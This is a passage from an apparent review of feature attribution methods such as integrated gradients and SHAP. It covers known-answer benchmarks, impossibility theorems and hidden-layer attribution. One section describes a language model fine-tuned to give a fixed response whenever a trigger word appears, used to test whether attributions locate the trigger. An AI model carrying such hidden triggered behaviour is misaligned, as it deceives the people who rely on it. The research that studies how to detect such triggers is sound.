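recall = Σ |aⱼgⱼ| / Σ |gⱼ|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels. Recall is the average size of the scores on those pixels. The pass mark is an F1 of 0.5.

IG failed with a black baseline and passed with the dark grey one, although the two colours look almost the same. Much of this improvement occurs because background pixels don't change along the path from the grey baseline, so they must score zero. They do change with the black baseline, and black disrupts this network's count. IG's background scores may therefore be correct for a comparison with a black image, but the benchmark's designers intended a different comparison.

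DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with SHAP, found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. It passed when Zhang and colleagues ignored signs and failed when they graded positive and negative scores separately. They used a black baseline for DeepSHAP too, which may partly explain the wrong signs.

In a simpler version of the task, the network counts white pixels on a black background and returns the remainder after division by 30. IG's precision and recall were optimal for nearly all images. But the correct scores, 1 for white and 0 for black, are the same as the pixel values, so a method that returned the image without using the network would score perfectly. Even random scores between −1 and 1, multiplied by the image, would have a precision of 1, a recall of about 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, which is a pass. Only the version with several colours and signed scores tests whether the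 attribution map depends on what the network computes.

The colour network also allowed a check of removal tests against a known answer. IG ranked first of eight methods on both insertion and deletion, but seventh by F1 for the winning colour's pixels. Both tests replaced missing pixels with black, which presumably favoured IG because its baseline was also black. Across the eight methods, the rank correlation with F1 was 0.02 for insertion and 0.47 for deletion. In a network without the disruptive channels, the correlations were higher, at 0.42 and 0.61. This fits the off-distribution explanation, but the second comparison also used a different F1, which covered all the coloured pixels, and eight methods are too few to estimate a correlation precisely.

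### The answer key involves a choice

Knowing every weight in a network doesn't determine how to divide credit for its output among the inputs. For *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks that each perform one kind of reasoning, and derived most of the correct attribution scores by setting inputs to a reference value. The table gives the mean squared error of two methods on five of these networks.

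| Hand-set network | IG | Shapley value, estimated by sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Logical AND | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| Logical OR | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| One feature sets another's weight | 0.000 | 0.073 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.175 | 0.055 |

IG can miss a cancellation between features. For example, let f(x, c) = ReLU(x − 2c), with input (1, 1) and a zero baseline. The ReLU is inactive along the whole path, so IG gives both features 0, while the Shapley values are ½ for x and −½ for c. Both pairs add up to the change in output, which is 0. But removing c would raise the output from 0 to 1, so IG's attribution would badly mislead someone who wants to know whether c matters. In medicine, c might be a recent dose of a fever-lowering drug, which makes a normal temperature less reassuring.

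In networks trained on the same cancellation task, IG's error fell to 0.060. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many units, so fewer gradients vanish. If so, IG's weakness is real, but the hand-set network makes it look larger than it is.

Testing attributions against known answers is also a good way to expose software errors. On a network with irrelevant inputs, DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9, while IG had none. Lee and colleagues traced DeepLIFT's error to Captum, a popular attribution library, which applied a normalisation step to probabilities instead of logits. When they corrected this, the error fell to zero.

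### Real molecules

Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, applied the hand-set approach to real molecules. They built 14 graph neural networks, which represent a molecule as atoms connected by bonds and pass messages between neighbouring atoms. Each network detects one chemical motif, a particular arrangement of atoms. The networks made no errors on millions of molecules, including many chosen because they resembled the motif.

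This design also removes the usual doubt about the baseline. An atom whose features are all zero can't send or receive messages, so the network treats it as absent.

A method passed for a motif only if it ranked every atom in the motif above every other atom, in every molecule that contained the motif. IG was the most successful method, but its result depended heavily on the last step of the network. Let pᵢ be the strength of the match at atom i. Matuszek and colleagues tried two ways of combining the matches:

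r₁ = maxᵢ pᵢ

r₂ = ReLU(1 − Πᵢ ReLU(1 − pᵢ))

Both r₁ and r₂ are positive only if at least one atom matches, so the two versions of a network classify every molecule in the same way. However, IG passed for one motif of 14 with r₁ and for 11 with r₂, while sampled Shapley values passed for two with either. r₁ is a maximum, which sends a gradient only to the atom with the strongest match and can be arbitrarily large, while r₂ never exceeds 1. These differences can affect IG because it depends on the network's values between the baseline and the molecule as well as on the final decision.

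A single misplaced atom is enough to fail the test, but some errors would mislead a chemist. In one molecule, IG gave a carbon atom outside the motif a higher score than the nitrogen group inside it. Matuszek and colleagues also built a network that detects its motif reliably but makes IG spread its scores across the whole molecule. They don't claim such failures are common in other networks.

### Outputs that can't see part of the image

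Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, started from ordinary trained classifiers, including VGG19 and ResNet-152. Their DiFull test arranges four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid, passes each separately through the convolutional layers, and gives each its own output. The output for the top-left photograph has no connection to the other three, so any attribution for that output outside the top-left quarter must be wrong. The test measures the share of positive attribution that falls in the correct quarter, which would be 25% for a uniform map.

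IG, the gradient map and guided backpropagation were all nearly perfect on this test, which they could hardly fail because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero. The result confirms that these methods don't assign influence to disconnected pixels, but it doesn't show how they rank the pixels within the correct photograph. Guided backpropagation passes even though its maps barely depend on the layers that determine the class.

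Grad-CAM did fail. It highlighted two of the four photographs, both of the same class, although only one of them was connected to the output. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight for the whole grid, so if a pattern in one photograph affects the output, Grad-CAM highlights that pattern wherever it occurs.

In an easier-to-build version of the test, called GridPG, the classifier sees the whole grid, and IG's positive scores for individual pixels were nearly as likely to fall outside the correct quarter as inside it. Blurring the IG maps greatly improved the results on VGG19, perhaps because positive and negative scores cancel within a region and leave a more informative total. But GridPG can't guarantee that the network uses only the correct quarter. If two photographs show different breeds of dog, the network may well use fur in one as evidence for the breed in the other. Rao and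 colleagues acknowledge that some apparent errors may therefore be faithful.

### Data with only one useful part

Shah and colleagues created BlockMNIST, whose images pair a digit with an uninformative pattern. When the digit's position varied, the gradient map highlighted both halves of the image, as did IG, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion, which covers one patch at a time. When the digit was always at the top, IG's maps highlighted only the digit.

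Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, because places that matter in other images leak into the map for this one. They proved that it can occur in a simplified setting. Suppose an input has ten entries, all zero except one of the first five, which is 1 or −1. The label is the sign of that entry. A network can solve this with

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

For the input with x₁ = 1, all five slopes are 1, although only x₁ carries the signal. The theorem shows that in very wide networks with one hidden layer, a solution with the largest possible safety margin has equally large gradients at every position where the signal could have appeared.

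Adversarial training changes this. It trains the network on inputs altered, within a set limit, to cause errors. If each entry can move by 0.35, the sum above isn't safe, because five such changes add up to 1.75 and can reverse the sign. A safer function ignores small values:

g(x) = Σᵢ [ReLU(xᵢ − ½) − ReLU(−xᵢ − ½)], for i from 1 to 5

With x₁ = 1, its slope is 1 for x₁ and 0 for the other four entries. When Shah and colleagues trained a network against changes of up to 0.35, its gradients singled out the entry with the signal. On BlockMNIST, the gradient and IG maps of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. Adversarial training improves the maps by changing the network, so they can't be used to explain the ordinary one.

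IG would give the correct answer for the plain sum too, since with a zero baseline an entry of 0 gets a score of 0. The pattern in BlockMNIST isn't black, so it can get a nonzero score. The model may also make some use of the pattern. Blanking it out almost never changed the predicted class, but it could still have changed the class score, in which case a nonzero IG score there would be correct.

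For ordinary photographs, they compared the two ends of each ranking with DiffROAR:

DiffROAR = accuracy after keeping the top k% − accuracy after keeping the bottom k%

Both accuracies come from networks retrained on the altered images, and a random ranking gives a difference of 0 on average. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the gradient map's result was negative when k was below about 40, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful. Adversarially trained networks had positive results. With 20% of pixels kept, the differences for three other architectures were about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points after ordinary training, compared with about 15 after adversarial training. The agreement with BlockMNIST matters because DiffROAR shares ROAR's problem that the retrained network may use different features.

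In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) also modified data sets so that the correct answer was known. They found several faults in saliency maps, attention weights and rationales (parts of the input that a model selects as the basis for its prediction).

### Four kinds of fault

Developers often want attributions to reveal faults in a model. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) deliberately introduced four kinds of fault and checked whether attribution maps revealed them.

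To test a spurious background, the researchers placed every bird on a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The trained network classified backgrounds with no animal with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the shortcut. They then compared each attribution map with a mask that gave all the credit to the background. IG's structural similarity (SSIM) to the mask was 0.70, the highest of 15 methods, while random noise scored almost zero. With a second mask, weighted by the method's own map of the empty background, IG scored 0.85. This comparison partly measures how consistent a method's maps are with each other. VarGrad's score of 0.075 with the first mask was one of the two lowest, but its score of 0.98 with the second was the highest.

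To test mislabelled examples, they flipped 10% of the training labels. The map for a mislabelled image closely resembled the map from a network that had learned the correct label, with an SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99 depending on the method. This makes the maps poor tools for finding labelling errors, but it doesn't make them unfaithful, because a network that has learned to label a particular bird as a dog may still be relying on the pixels that show the bird.

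Re-initialized weights gave the familiar result that guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation barely react to the upper layers.

To test off-distribution inputs, Adebayo and colleagues showed pictures of clothes to networks trained on digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet, and compared the maps with those from a network trained on clothes. The IG maps looked alike (SSIM between 0.67 and 0.70), but their pixel rankings were unrelated (rank correlations within 0.003 of zero). Multiplying by the image can't fully explain this resemblance, because the gradient map's SSIM was also 0.70 for two of the three networks.

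### Transformers

Most of these tests used convolutional networks. Lee and colleagues also trained a small vision transformer to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds that didn't predict the label. On average, 67.5% of its IG attribution fell on the shape, compared with 94.9% for a convolutional network. The transformer may have used the background more, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that IG was less accurate for it.

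The results of their language test are harder to excuse. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt, and made a second version that does so more reliably. The table gives the average share of the attribution that fell on the trigger, which can be negative because attributions are signed.

| Method | First version | More reliable version |
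|---|---|---|
| Replacing one token at a time | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley value, estimated by sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| IG | −0.006 | 0.040 |

Replacing tokens has an advantage here, because the model's behaviour is defined by whether the trigger is present. But an attribution that puts only 4% of its total on the one word that controls the response isn't much use for finding that word. Lee and colleagues blame the straight-line path, because the points between two tokens have no meaning. Using too few steps along the path could also contribute.

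*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that IG with an all-zero baseline gave too much weight to early tokens and obscured "Columbia", the word it treats as decisive. It concludes that IG performs poorly for language models. This is weaker evidence than the trigger test because the choice of decisive word is the paper's own judgement, and because its version of IG takes the vector length of each token's scores instead of their sum, so positive and negative contributions can't cancel.

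A better baseline may improve attributions for some models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a model trained to fill in masked tokens, so its mask token is a learned representation of missing information. Models that only predict the next token have no such baseline. The paper also says the model was trained on the states along the path from the baseline to the input. This seems too strong, because training uses masks and real tokens but not blends of the two.

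### Findings that recur

In the tests with hand-set weights and with designed data, IG's success depended on how the network reached its answer, even when the answers were the same. Changing the last step of the molecule networks changed IG's results, and so did adversarial training on BlockMNIST. Good results on one architecture are therefore weak evidence about another, and the poor results on transformers deserve more weight than IG's exact scores on small hand-set networks.

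Integrated gradients (IG) needs a suitable baseline, but it can fail even with one. A suitable baseline fixed IG's attributions on the colour task, but IG still failed on some molecules where the baseline did represent absence. IG is most dependable at giving zero to inputs that have no connection to the output, which its axioms guarantee, and less dependable at ranking the inputs that do have a connection.

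### What people did with the maps

Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. The participants saw photographs, predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

Participants shown gradient or SmoothGrad maps gave a normal model a median rating of 4 and a model that relied on the background a median rating of 2. Those shown IG maps gave both models a median rating of 3, even though IG's maps had matched the background mask best. Most participants noticed that the maps for the faulty model didn't highlight what they expected, but some recommended that model anyway.

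They rejected the models with the other three faults much more firmly, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. The maps rarely influenced those decisions. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might rely on maps more when they can't tell whether the predictions are right.

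## Can an attribution predict how the output responds to a changed input?

When a model rejects a loan application, the applicant usually wants to know what to change. An attribution lists how much income, savings and existing debt contributed to the model's score, but a positive number for savings doesn't guarantee that saving more would help.

Functions of a single feature are enough to test this reading. With baseline 0 and input 1, every complete method, including IG and SHAP, gives the only feature a score of f(1) − f(0), so they all agree on these four functions:

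| Function | Attribution | Slope at 1 | Change in output when x rises from 1 to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | +0.100 |
| 3x² − 2x³ | 1 | 0 | −0.032 |
| 4x − 3x² | 1 | −2 | −0.230 |
| x² − x | 0 | 1 | +0.110 |

The first three functions get the same attribution, but a small increase in x raises the first, barely changes the second and lowers the third. The third function peaks at x = ⅔ and is falling at x = 1. If x is savings, this applicant has gained from saving but would lose by saving more. The last function gets an attribution of zero, although its output responds to x more strongly than the first function's. All four attributions are correct shares of the difference from the baseline, but they don't determine how the output responds when x changes.

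### No better than a coin

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem affects every complete and linear method, including IG and SHAP. They treat reading an attribution as a hypothesis test. The user has two hypotheses about the model near the input, for example:

- H₀: raising savings slightly lowers the score.
- H₁: raising savings slightly raises the score.

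The user looks at the attribution and picks one. Specificity is the probability of picking H₀ when H₀ is true, and sensitivity is the probability of picking H₁ when H₁ is true. Both refer to the least favourable model for which the hypothesis holds. The theorem is

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a fair coin has a specificity and a sensitivity of ½, which already reaches this limit.

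Besides completeness and linearity, the theorem needs two assumptions. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the region that the hypotheses describe. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to contain functions that behave in a chosen way inside that region and bend freely outside it. Neural networks easily satisfy this. In the case of one feature, a single ReLU is enough:

f(x) = (4/3)x − (10/3) × ReLU(x − 0.9)

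g(x) = (8/9)x + (10/9) × ReLU(x − 0.9)

Both functions are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so both get an attribution of 1. But above 0.9, f has a slope of −2 and g has a slope of 2. The same construction works for any slope s and any attribution c. The function runs in a straight line from (0, 0) to (0.9, c − 0.1s), then in another with slope s to (1, c).

Let p be the probability that the user picks H₁ after seeing an attribution of 1. The user sees the same number for f and g, so p is the same for both. Since H₁ is true of g, the sensitivity is at most p. Since H₀ is true of f, the specificity is at most 1 − p, so the two add up to at most 1. With more features, the model can be a sum of separate functions, one per feature. Changing one function affects only that feature's attribution, so showing the user the full list of attributions doesn't help.

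### How often the sign is wrong

The theorem is about the worst case. A method that got the direction right for 99% of trained networks could still have zero specificity and zero sensitivity, because each is measured on the model where the method does worst. The theorem's practical importance depends on how often such models occur.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also calculated an average case. For a simple family of polynomials, the attribution and the slope have different signs between 25% and 50% of the time. This result depends heavily on using a range of values as the baseline instead of a single point.

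For example, let f(x) = a₁x + a₂x², where a₁ and a₂ are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero. If the baselines cover the range from −1 to 1 evenly, the average attribution at x = 0 is −a₂/3, while the slope there is a₁. These two values are independent, so their signs disagree half the time. With a single baseline at 0 and an input of 1, the attribution is a₁ + a₂ and the slope is a₁ + 2a₂, and their signs disagree only about 10% of the time. That error rate may still be too high for advising loan applicants.

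The experiments are more relevant to real models. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets and used attributions for two tasks. For recourse, they tested whether attributions could show if changing a feature would move the output in the desired direction, and for finding spurious features, whether they could show if the output responds to a feature that shouldn't matter, such as a watermark on an image.

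IG and SHAP often performed close to chance. Gradients and LIME did better on some of the tabular data, which fits the theorem because neither method is complete. But on images, every method was close to chance, so dropping completeness is evidently not enough to make an attribution useful for these tasks.

### Questions that match the baseline

One could fairly object that IG is meant to account for a difference from a baseline, not to predict the effect of small changes. For a model with a single feature, IG gives exactly how much the output would change if that feature returned to its baseline. The theorem doesn't apply in this case because the region in question includes the baseline, so the function can't vary freely there.

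With many features the answer is no longer exact, but IG seems to do better when the change being predicted sets features to their baseline values. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* trained a small module that adds a correction to a language model's internal activations at each token. Together, the corrections make the model behave more as if someone had added a suggestion to the prompt or removed one. IG divided the total effect among the corrections, with no corrections as the baseline. The experimenters then set individual corrections to zero and measured how much of the effect disappeared.

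For each text, they compared the attributions with the measured effects of ten corrections. The median rank correlation was 0.58 for Gemma-4-E4B-it and 0.68 for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Ranking the corrections by size alone gave 0.36 and 0.53, so integrated gradients improved on that baseline, though by less than its own correlations might suggest. The test was also easier because five of the corrections had the largest attributions and the other five were random, which gives a wider spread than ten typical corrections would.

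Predicting the direction of an effect can be harder than predicting its size. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, studied 116 units of a sparse autoencoder for the early language model GPT-2 Small. They trained a small network to predict the sentiment of film reviews from these units and attributed its output to them. Then they increased each unit's activation and measured how much GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" shifted.

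For both IG and SHAP, the attributions had a rank correlation of about 0.28 with the size of the shift. Their correlations with its direction were −0.05 for IG and −0.16 for SHAP, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that researchers should test size and direction separately. That is good advice, but their experiment is a harsh test of IG because the attributions explain the small network, while the measured shifts come from GPT-2, and the two may use the same unit differently.

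They also compared pairs of sentences that differed by a known edit. When the edit added a clause expressing sentiment, the attributions identified the affected units fairly well, scoring 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. When the edit deleted the only sentiment word, the score was 0.52. The edited sentence no longer contains that word, so an attribution for that sentence can hardly give it credit.

### What simpler models would allow

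The functions f and g above depend on a sharp bend just outside the region of interest. If a user knew that the model had no such bends, the attribution would be more useful. Suppose the slope of a one-feature function changes at a rate of at most β. Moving the input by v then changes the output by the slope times v, give or take

βv²/2

For x² − x, the slope changes at a constant rate of 2. At x = 1 the slope is 1, so raising x by 0.1 must change the output by between 0.09 and 0.11. The actual change is 0.11.

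A similar limit applies to IG. With baseline 0 and input 1, the attribution is the average slope between them, and the slope at 1 can differ from that average by at most β/2. An attribution of 1 therefore guarantees a positive slope at 1 if β is less than 2. For 4x − 3x², β is 6, so the slope at 1 could be as low as 1 − 3 = −2, and the actual slope there is −2.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, develop this idea into a general theory for tabular data. A user who knows the model's output for one input, and the class of functions the model belongs to, can already rule out some functions. The researchers call an explanation informative if, on a random sample of other inputs, it rules out some pattern of outputs that this knowledge alone would allow.

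Their results for several methods depend on how complex the model can be. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, even one whose steepness has a known limit. They become informative if there is also a limit on how fast the slope can change. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees of limited depth.

The result for SHAP holds even when the model is a sum of deep trees that each use one feature, although SHAP gives each feature's contribution exactly in that case. A deep tree can treat one narrow range of incomes differently from all others, so knowing exactly what an income of 40,000 contributed doesn't constrain what 41,000 would contribute. No finite number of explanations fixes this, because the tree can treat a narrow range around each explained income differently.

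This standard is very demanding because it requires certainty. A user may be satisfied with a conclusion that is probably right, and trained models rarely behave differently on exactly the inputs someone has asked about. Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic version to future work. They also say that explanations can be useful heuristics for debugging or exploring data. They are concerned with legal and safety-critical decisions, where people need conclusions they can rely on.

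Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) showed in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that a feature can have a SHAP value of zero on every record and still affect the output. This can happen because SHAP fills in missing features with values from other records, which produces combinations that never occur in the data. Analysts often average the absolute SHAP values over a data set and discard features with a low average, so they can discard a feature that affects the output.

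A data set with three records is enough to show this. The table gives a model's output for every combination of x₁ and x₂. The combinations that occur in the data are in bold.

| | x₁ = 0 | x₁ = 1 | x₁ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ = 0 | **1** | **−1** | 0 |
| x₂ = 1 | −5 | 5 | **0** |

For x₁ in the first record, (0, 0), SHAP averages two effects. Fixing x₁ at 0 first, while x₂ still varies over the data, changes the average output from 0 to ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−5) = −1. Fixing x₁ after x₂ changes it from 0 to 1. These effects, −1 and 1, average to zero. The two effects also cancel for (1, 0), and both are zero for (2, 1). So x₁ has a SHAP value of zero on all three records, although changing it from 0 to 1 in the first record gives the second record and changes the output from 1 to −1.

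Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose to fix this by shuffling each column of the data independently before computing the SHAP values. Shuffling produces the missing combinations, and at (0, 1) the value for x₁ is −3. They prove that a feature with a small average on the shuffled data has little effect on the predictions, so an analyst can safely discard it.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of defining the question, changing the input accordingly, and running the model again. Their theorem doesn't limit this approach, because the approach uses the model's outputs for inputs in the region the question is about.

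The amount of computation needed depends on how broad the question is. An applicant who asks how an extra 5,000 of income would change the output needs only one more run of the model. The applicant could test many such changes with the computation that one IG attribution takes. The changed application should still be possible. If the model also uses the debt-to-income ratio, for instance, that feature has to change along with income.

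Questions about every combination of small changes take many more model runs to answer. Bilodeau and colleagues need about 20,000 runs for a model with ten features, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features. Trying just two values for each feature takes 1,024 runs with ten features, but about 10³⁰ with a hundred. For an image with thousands of pixels, trying every combination is infeasible. Attributions may still help researchers choose which changes to try, provided they then test those changes on the model.

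Some researchers demand that every attribution be stable, but a score designed for recourse cannot always be both stable and helpful. Suppose a model rejects every x between −1 and 1 and accepts everything else, and a person can change x by at most 1. At x = 0.1 only an increase helps, and at x = −0.1 only a decrease does, so a helpful score is positive at 0.1 and negative at −0.1. If the score varies smoothly, it must be zero at x = 0, and a person there gets no advice although either direction would work. If it jumps, two nearly identical people get opposite advice.

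Bilodeau and colleagues go further on their conference poster, arguing that understanding a model isn't a well-defined goal until someone names a concrete task. In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from the history of three families of explanations: saliency maps, attention weights and explanations for graph networks. In each case, researchers introduced a method with simple demonstrations, later tests cast doubt on it, and further tests gave conflicting results. Chaszczewicz concludes that none of these methods reliably explains a model regardless of the task, and that even a perfect measure of faithfulness wouldn't show whether users draw the right conclusions from the explanations.

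The contradictory results of randomization and removal tests support this view. But judging explanations by task doesn't always count against IG. If a bank must explain why this quarter's forecast differs from last quarter's, the question supplies the baseline, and the bank needs contributions that add up to the difference. This additive property is of little use to the rejected applicant.

### Equally good models with opposite rankings

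Many organisations retrain their models regularly, and retraining can change the ranking of features even when accuracy stays the same. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that such changes are unavoidable when features are strongly related. They checked the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step.

They consider rankings of features by their overall importance to a model, such as the average absolute SHAP value, and define three properties:

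- Faithful: if feature j is more important than feature k in the model, j ranks higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model in the class.
- Complete: for every pair of features, one ranks above the other.

Completeness here means there are no ties, and is unrelated to the completeness axiom. The theorem also assumes the Rashomon property, which means that for any two related features, some model in the class relies more on the first and another relies more on the second. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, the models f(x) = x₁ and f(x) = x₂ make identical predictions, but their features rank in opposite orders.

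The proof starts with a complete ranking, which must put one of the two features first, say x₁. If the ranking is also stable, it must put x₁ first for every model. But some model relies more on x₂, so the ranking is unfaithful to that model.

Completeness is unnecessary under these definitions. Faithfulness to the first model already requires ranking x₁ above x₂, and faithfulness to the second requires the reverse. No single ranking can do both, and a tie satisfies neither requirement. All three properties matter only under a weaker definition of faithfulness, which allows ties but forbids ranking two features in the wrong order. That definition is also the one that fits the solution Caraker and colleagues propose.

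Their solution is to train many models with different random seeds and average the SHAP values. Features with equal roles then get about equal averages, and the analyst reports a tie. They recommend at least 25 models to bring the rate of reversals below 1%. A particular pair of features needs about 2.71 × (σ/Δ)² models, where Δ is the true gap between the two features' average importance and σ is how much the gap varies between trainings. If σ is three times Δ, this gives 25 models.

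The problem seems to be common, as Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets. Their predictions of how severe the instability gets are less secure than their central theorem. That theorem, one of 305 in their Lean project, needs only the Rashomon property, but the numerical predictions rest on further assumptions about how training works. For gradient-boosted trees, a popular method for tabular data, they predict that one of two features with a correlation of 0.9 gets 5.26 times as many splits as the other. They measured ratios between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees.

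Caraker and colleagues say that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity can't coexist. This is a mistake, since IG and SHAP have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows that correct attributions for a model may not reveal how that model responds to a changed input, whereas Caraker and colleagues' theorem shows that a ranking can be right for one model and wrong for another that is just as accurate.

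Averaging attributions over retrained models is therefore sensible for a scientist who wants to know which measurements carry information about a disease, but less suitable for explaining an individual decision. If the model that rejected an applicant relies on income and ignores a closely related feature, an explanation that ranks the two equally is wrong about that model.

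## How are attributions computed for hidden layers?

Input attributions can't show which parts of a network produce its output, because networks with different internal units can compute the same function. To find out, researchers score the hidden units instead. Most of the methods adapt gradient times input or integrated gradients (IG). Unlike inputs, a hidden unit and its neighbours all get their values from the layers below, so a method has to specify what else changes when the unit moves from its baseline value to its actual one. Different choices can lead to very different scores.

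### Which units to score

The simplest unit is a neuron, a single number that the network computes on the way to its output. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each token also has a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer updates. The layer's attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and its MLP, a small network that processes each token separately, adds a further contribution:

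rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

Here rᵢ is the residual stream after layer i, aᵢ is the combined output of the attention heads, and mᵢ is the output of the MLP. Researchers can score any of these, or the output of a single head. If what they score is a vector, its score is the sum of the scores of its entries.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that "MLP neuron" can mean either a number in the MLP's wide middle layer or a number in its output. A nonlinear function acts on each middle-layer number separately, which favors storing distinct information in each one. The output numbers are only weighted sums of the middle-layer numbers.

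Sparse autoencoders provide another kind of unit. They write a list of activations a as a weighted sum of learned directions vⱼ:

a = Σⱼ fⱼvⱼ + b + ε

Here fⱼ are the features, b is a constant, and ε is what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) found that ε accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. They also score ε as a unit, so the total includes everything the model computes, even though nobody can interpret ε.

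### Following the layer as the input changes

A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to compare the methods:

h₁ = x, h₂ = x², F = h₁ × h₂

As x goes from a baseline of 0 to 1, both units and the output also go from 0 to 1.

Activation times gradient is the hidden-layer version of gradient times input:

h × ∂F/∂h

The slope of F with respect to each unit is the value of the other unit, so at x = 1 both get a score of 1. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, criticise this method for saturating, as gradient times input does, and for overshooting. For an output of max(h − 1, 0) at h = 1.1, it gives a score of 1.1, although the output is only 0.1. (Their paper puts the input just below the threshold, where the slope is 0 and the score would be 0 too.)

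They proposed conductance, which is the part of the IG attribution that passes through a given unit. By the chain rule, the slope of the output with respect to an input is a sum of terms, one for each hidden unit in a layer. Conductance keeps the term for one unit h and adds it up over the inputs:

Cond(h) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h) × (∂h/∂xᵢ) dα

The slopes are evaluated at the point x′ + α(x − x′), which is α in the example. The slope of F with respect to h₁ is α², and h₁ rises at a rate of 1, so its conductance is the integral of α², which is ⅓. The slope with respect to h₂ is α, and h₂ rises at a rate of 2α, so its conductance is the integral of 2α², which is ⅔.

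Without the sum over inputs, the formula shows which pixels act through a particular unit. Dhamdhere and colleagues used this to find that one filter in an image classifier responds to glare. But their implementation needed custom gradient operators and scaled so badly that they limited one experiment to 100 images.

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, noticed that the sum over inputs simplifies. Together, the terms (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂h/∂xᵢ give the rate at which h changes along the path, so

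Cond(h) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h) × (dh/dα) dα

A program can approximate this by taking n steps from the baseline to the input, multiplying the slope at each step by the change in h since the previous step, and adding up the results. With 10 steps, the example gives 0.385 and 0.715, which add up to 1.1 instead of 1. With 100 steps, the total is 1.01.

This form shows that conductance is a path method applied to the hidden layer. The path is the curve the activations trace as the input changes, here h₂ = h₁². Since F is a product, the score of h₁ is the area under this curve, ⅓. The shortcut doesn't show which inputs acted through the unit, because it combines them from the start. Lundstrom and colleagues later proposed an efficient way to estimate a neuron's contribution to one region of an IG map.

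Internal influence, from Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, is the average slope over a chosen distribution P of inputs:

Inf(h) = ∫ (∂F/∂h) × P(x) dx

If P covers the line from baseline to input evenly, the scores in the example are ⅓ for h₁ and ½ for h₂. If P instead covers all photographs of cats, the score describes how the network treats the whole class. F can be the difference between two class scores. When Leino and colleagues used the "sports car" score minus the "convertible" score, the most influential unit usually responded to the top of the car.

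### Moving the layer by itself

Marks and colleagues treat hidden units as if they were inputs. The layers below supply the start and end values, h′ and h, and the activations move between them in a straight line:

IGⱼ = (hⱼ − h′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(h′ + α(h − h′))/∂hⱼ dα

In the example, this gives ½ to each unit. Halfway along the path, both units equal ½, which the network can never produce because h₂ is ¼ whenever h₁ is ½. Such impossible activations are the hidden-layer counterpart of off-distribution inputs. Conductance avoids them, at least in the sense that its path contains only activations the network produces from points on the input path.

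Alternatively, one unit can vary while the others stay at their actual values. If h₁ goes from 0 to 1 while h₂ stays at 1, the slope is 1 throughout, so h₁ gets a score of 1. h₂ also gets 1 when it varies alone. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, a score computed this way equals the drop in output from ablating that unit by setting it to its baseline value. But the scores add up to 2 although the output changes by only 1, because the output needs both units and each gets full credit for the change.

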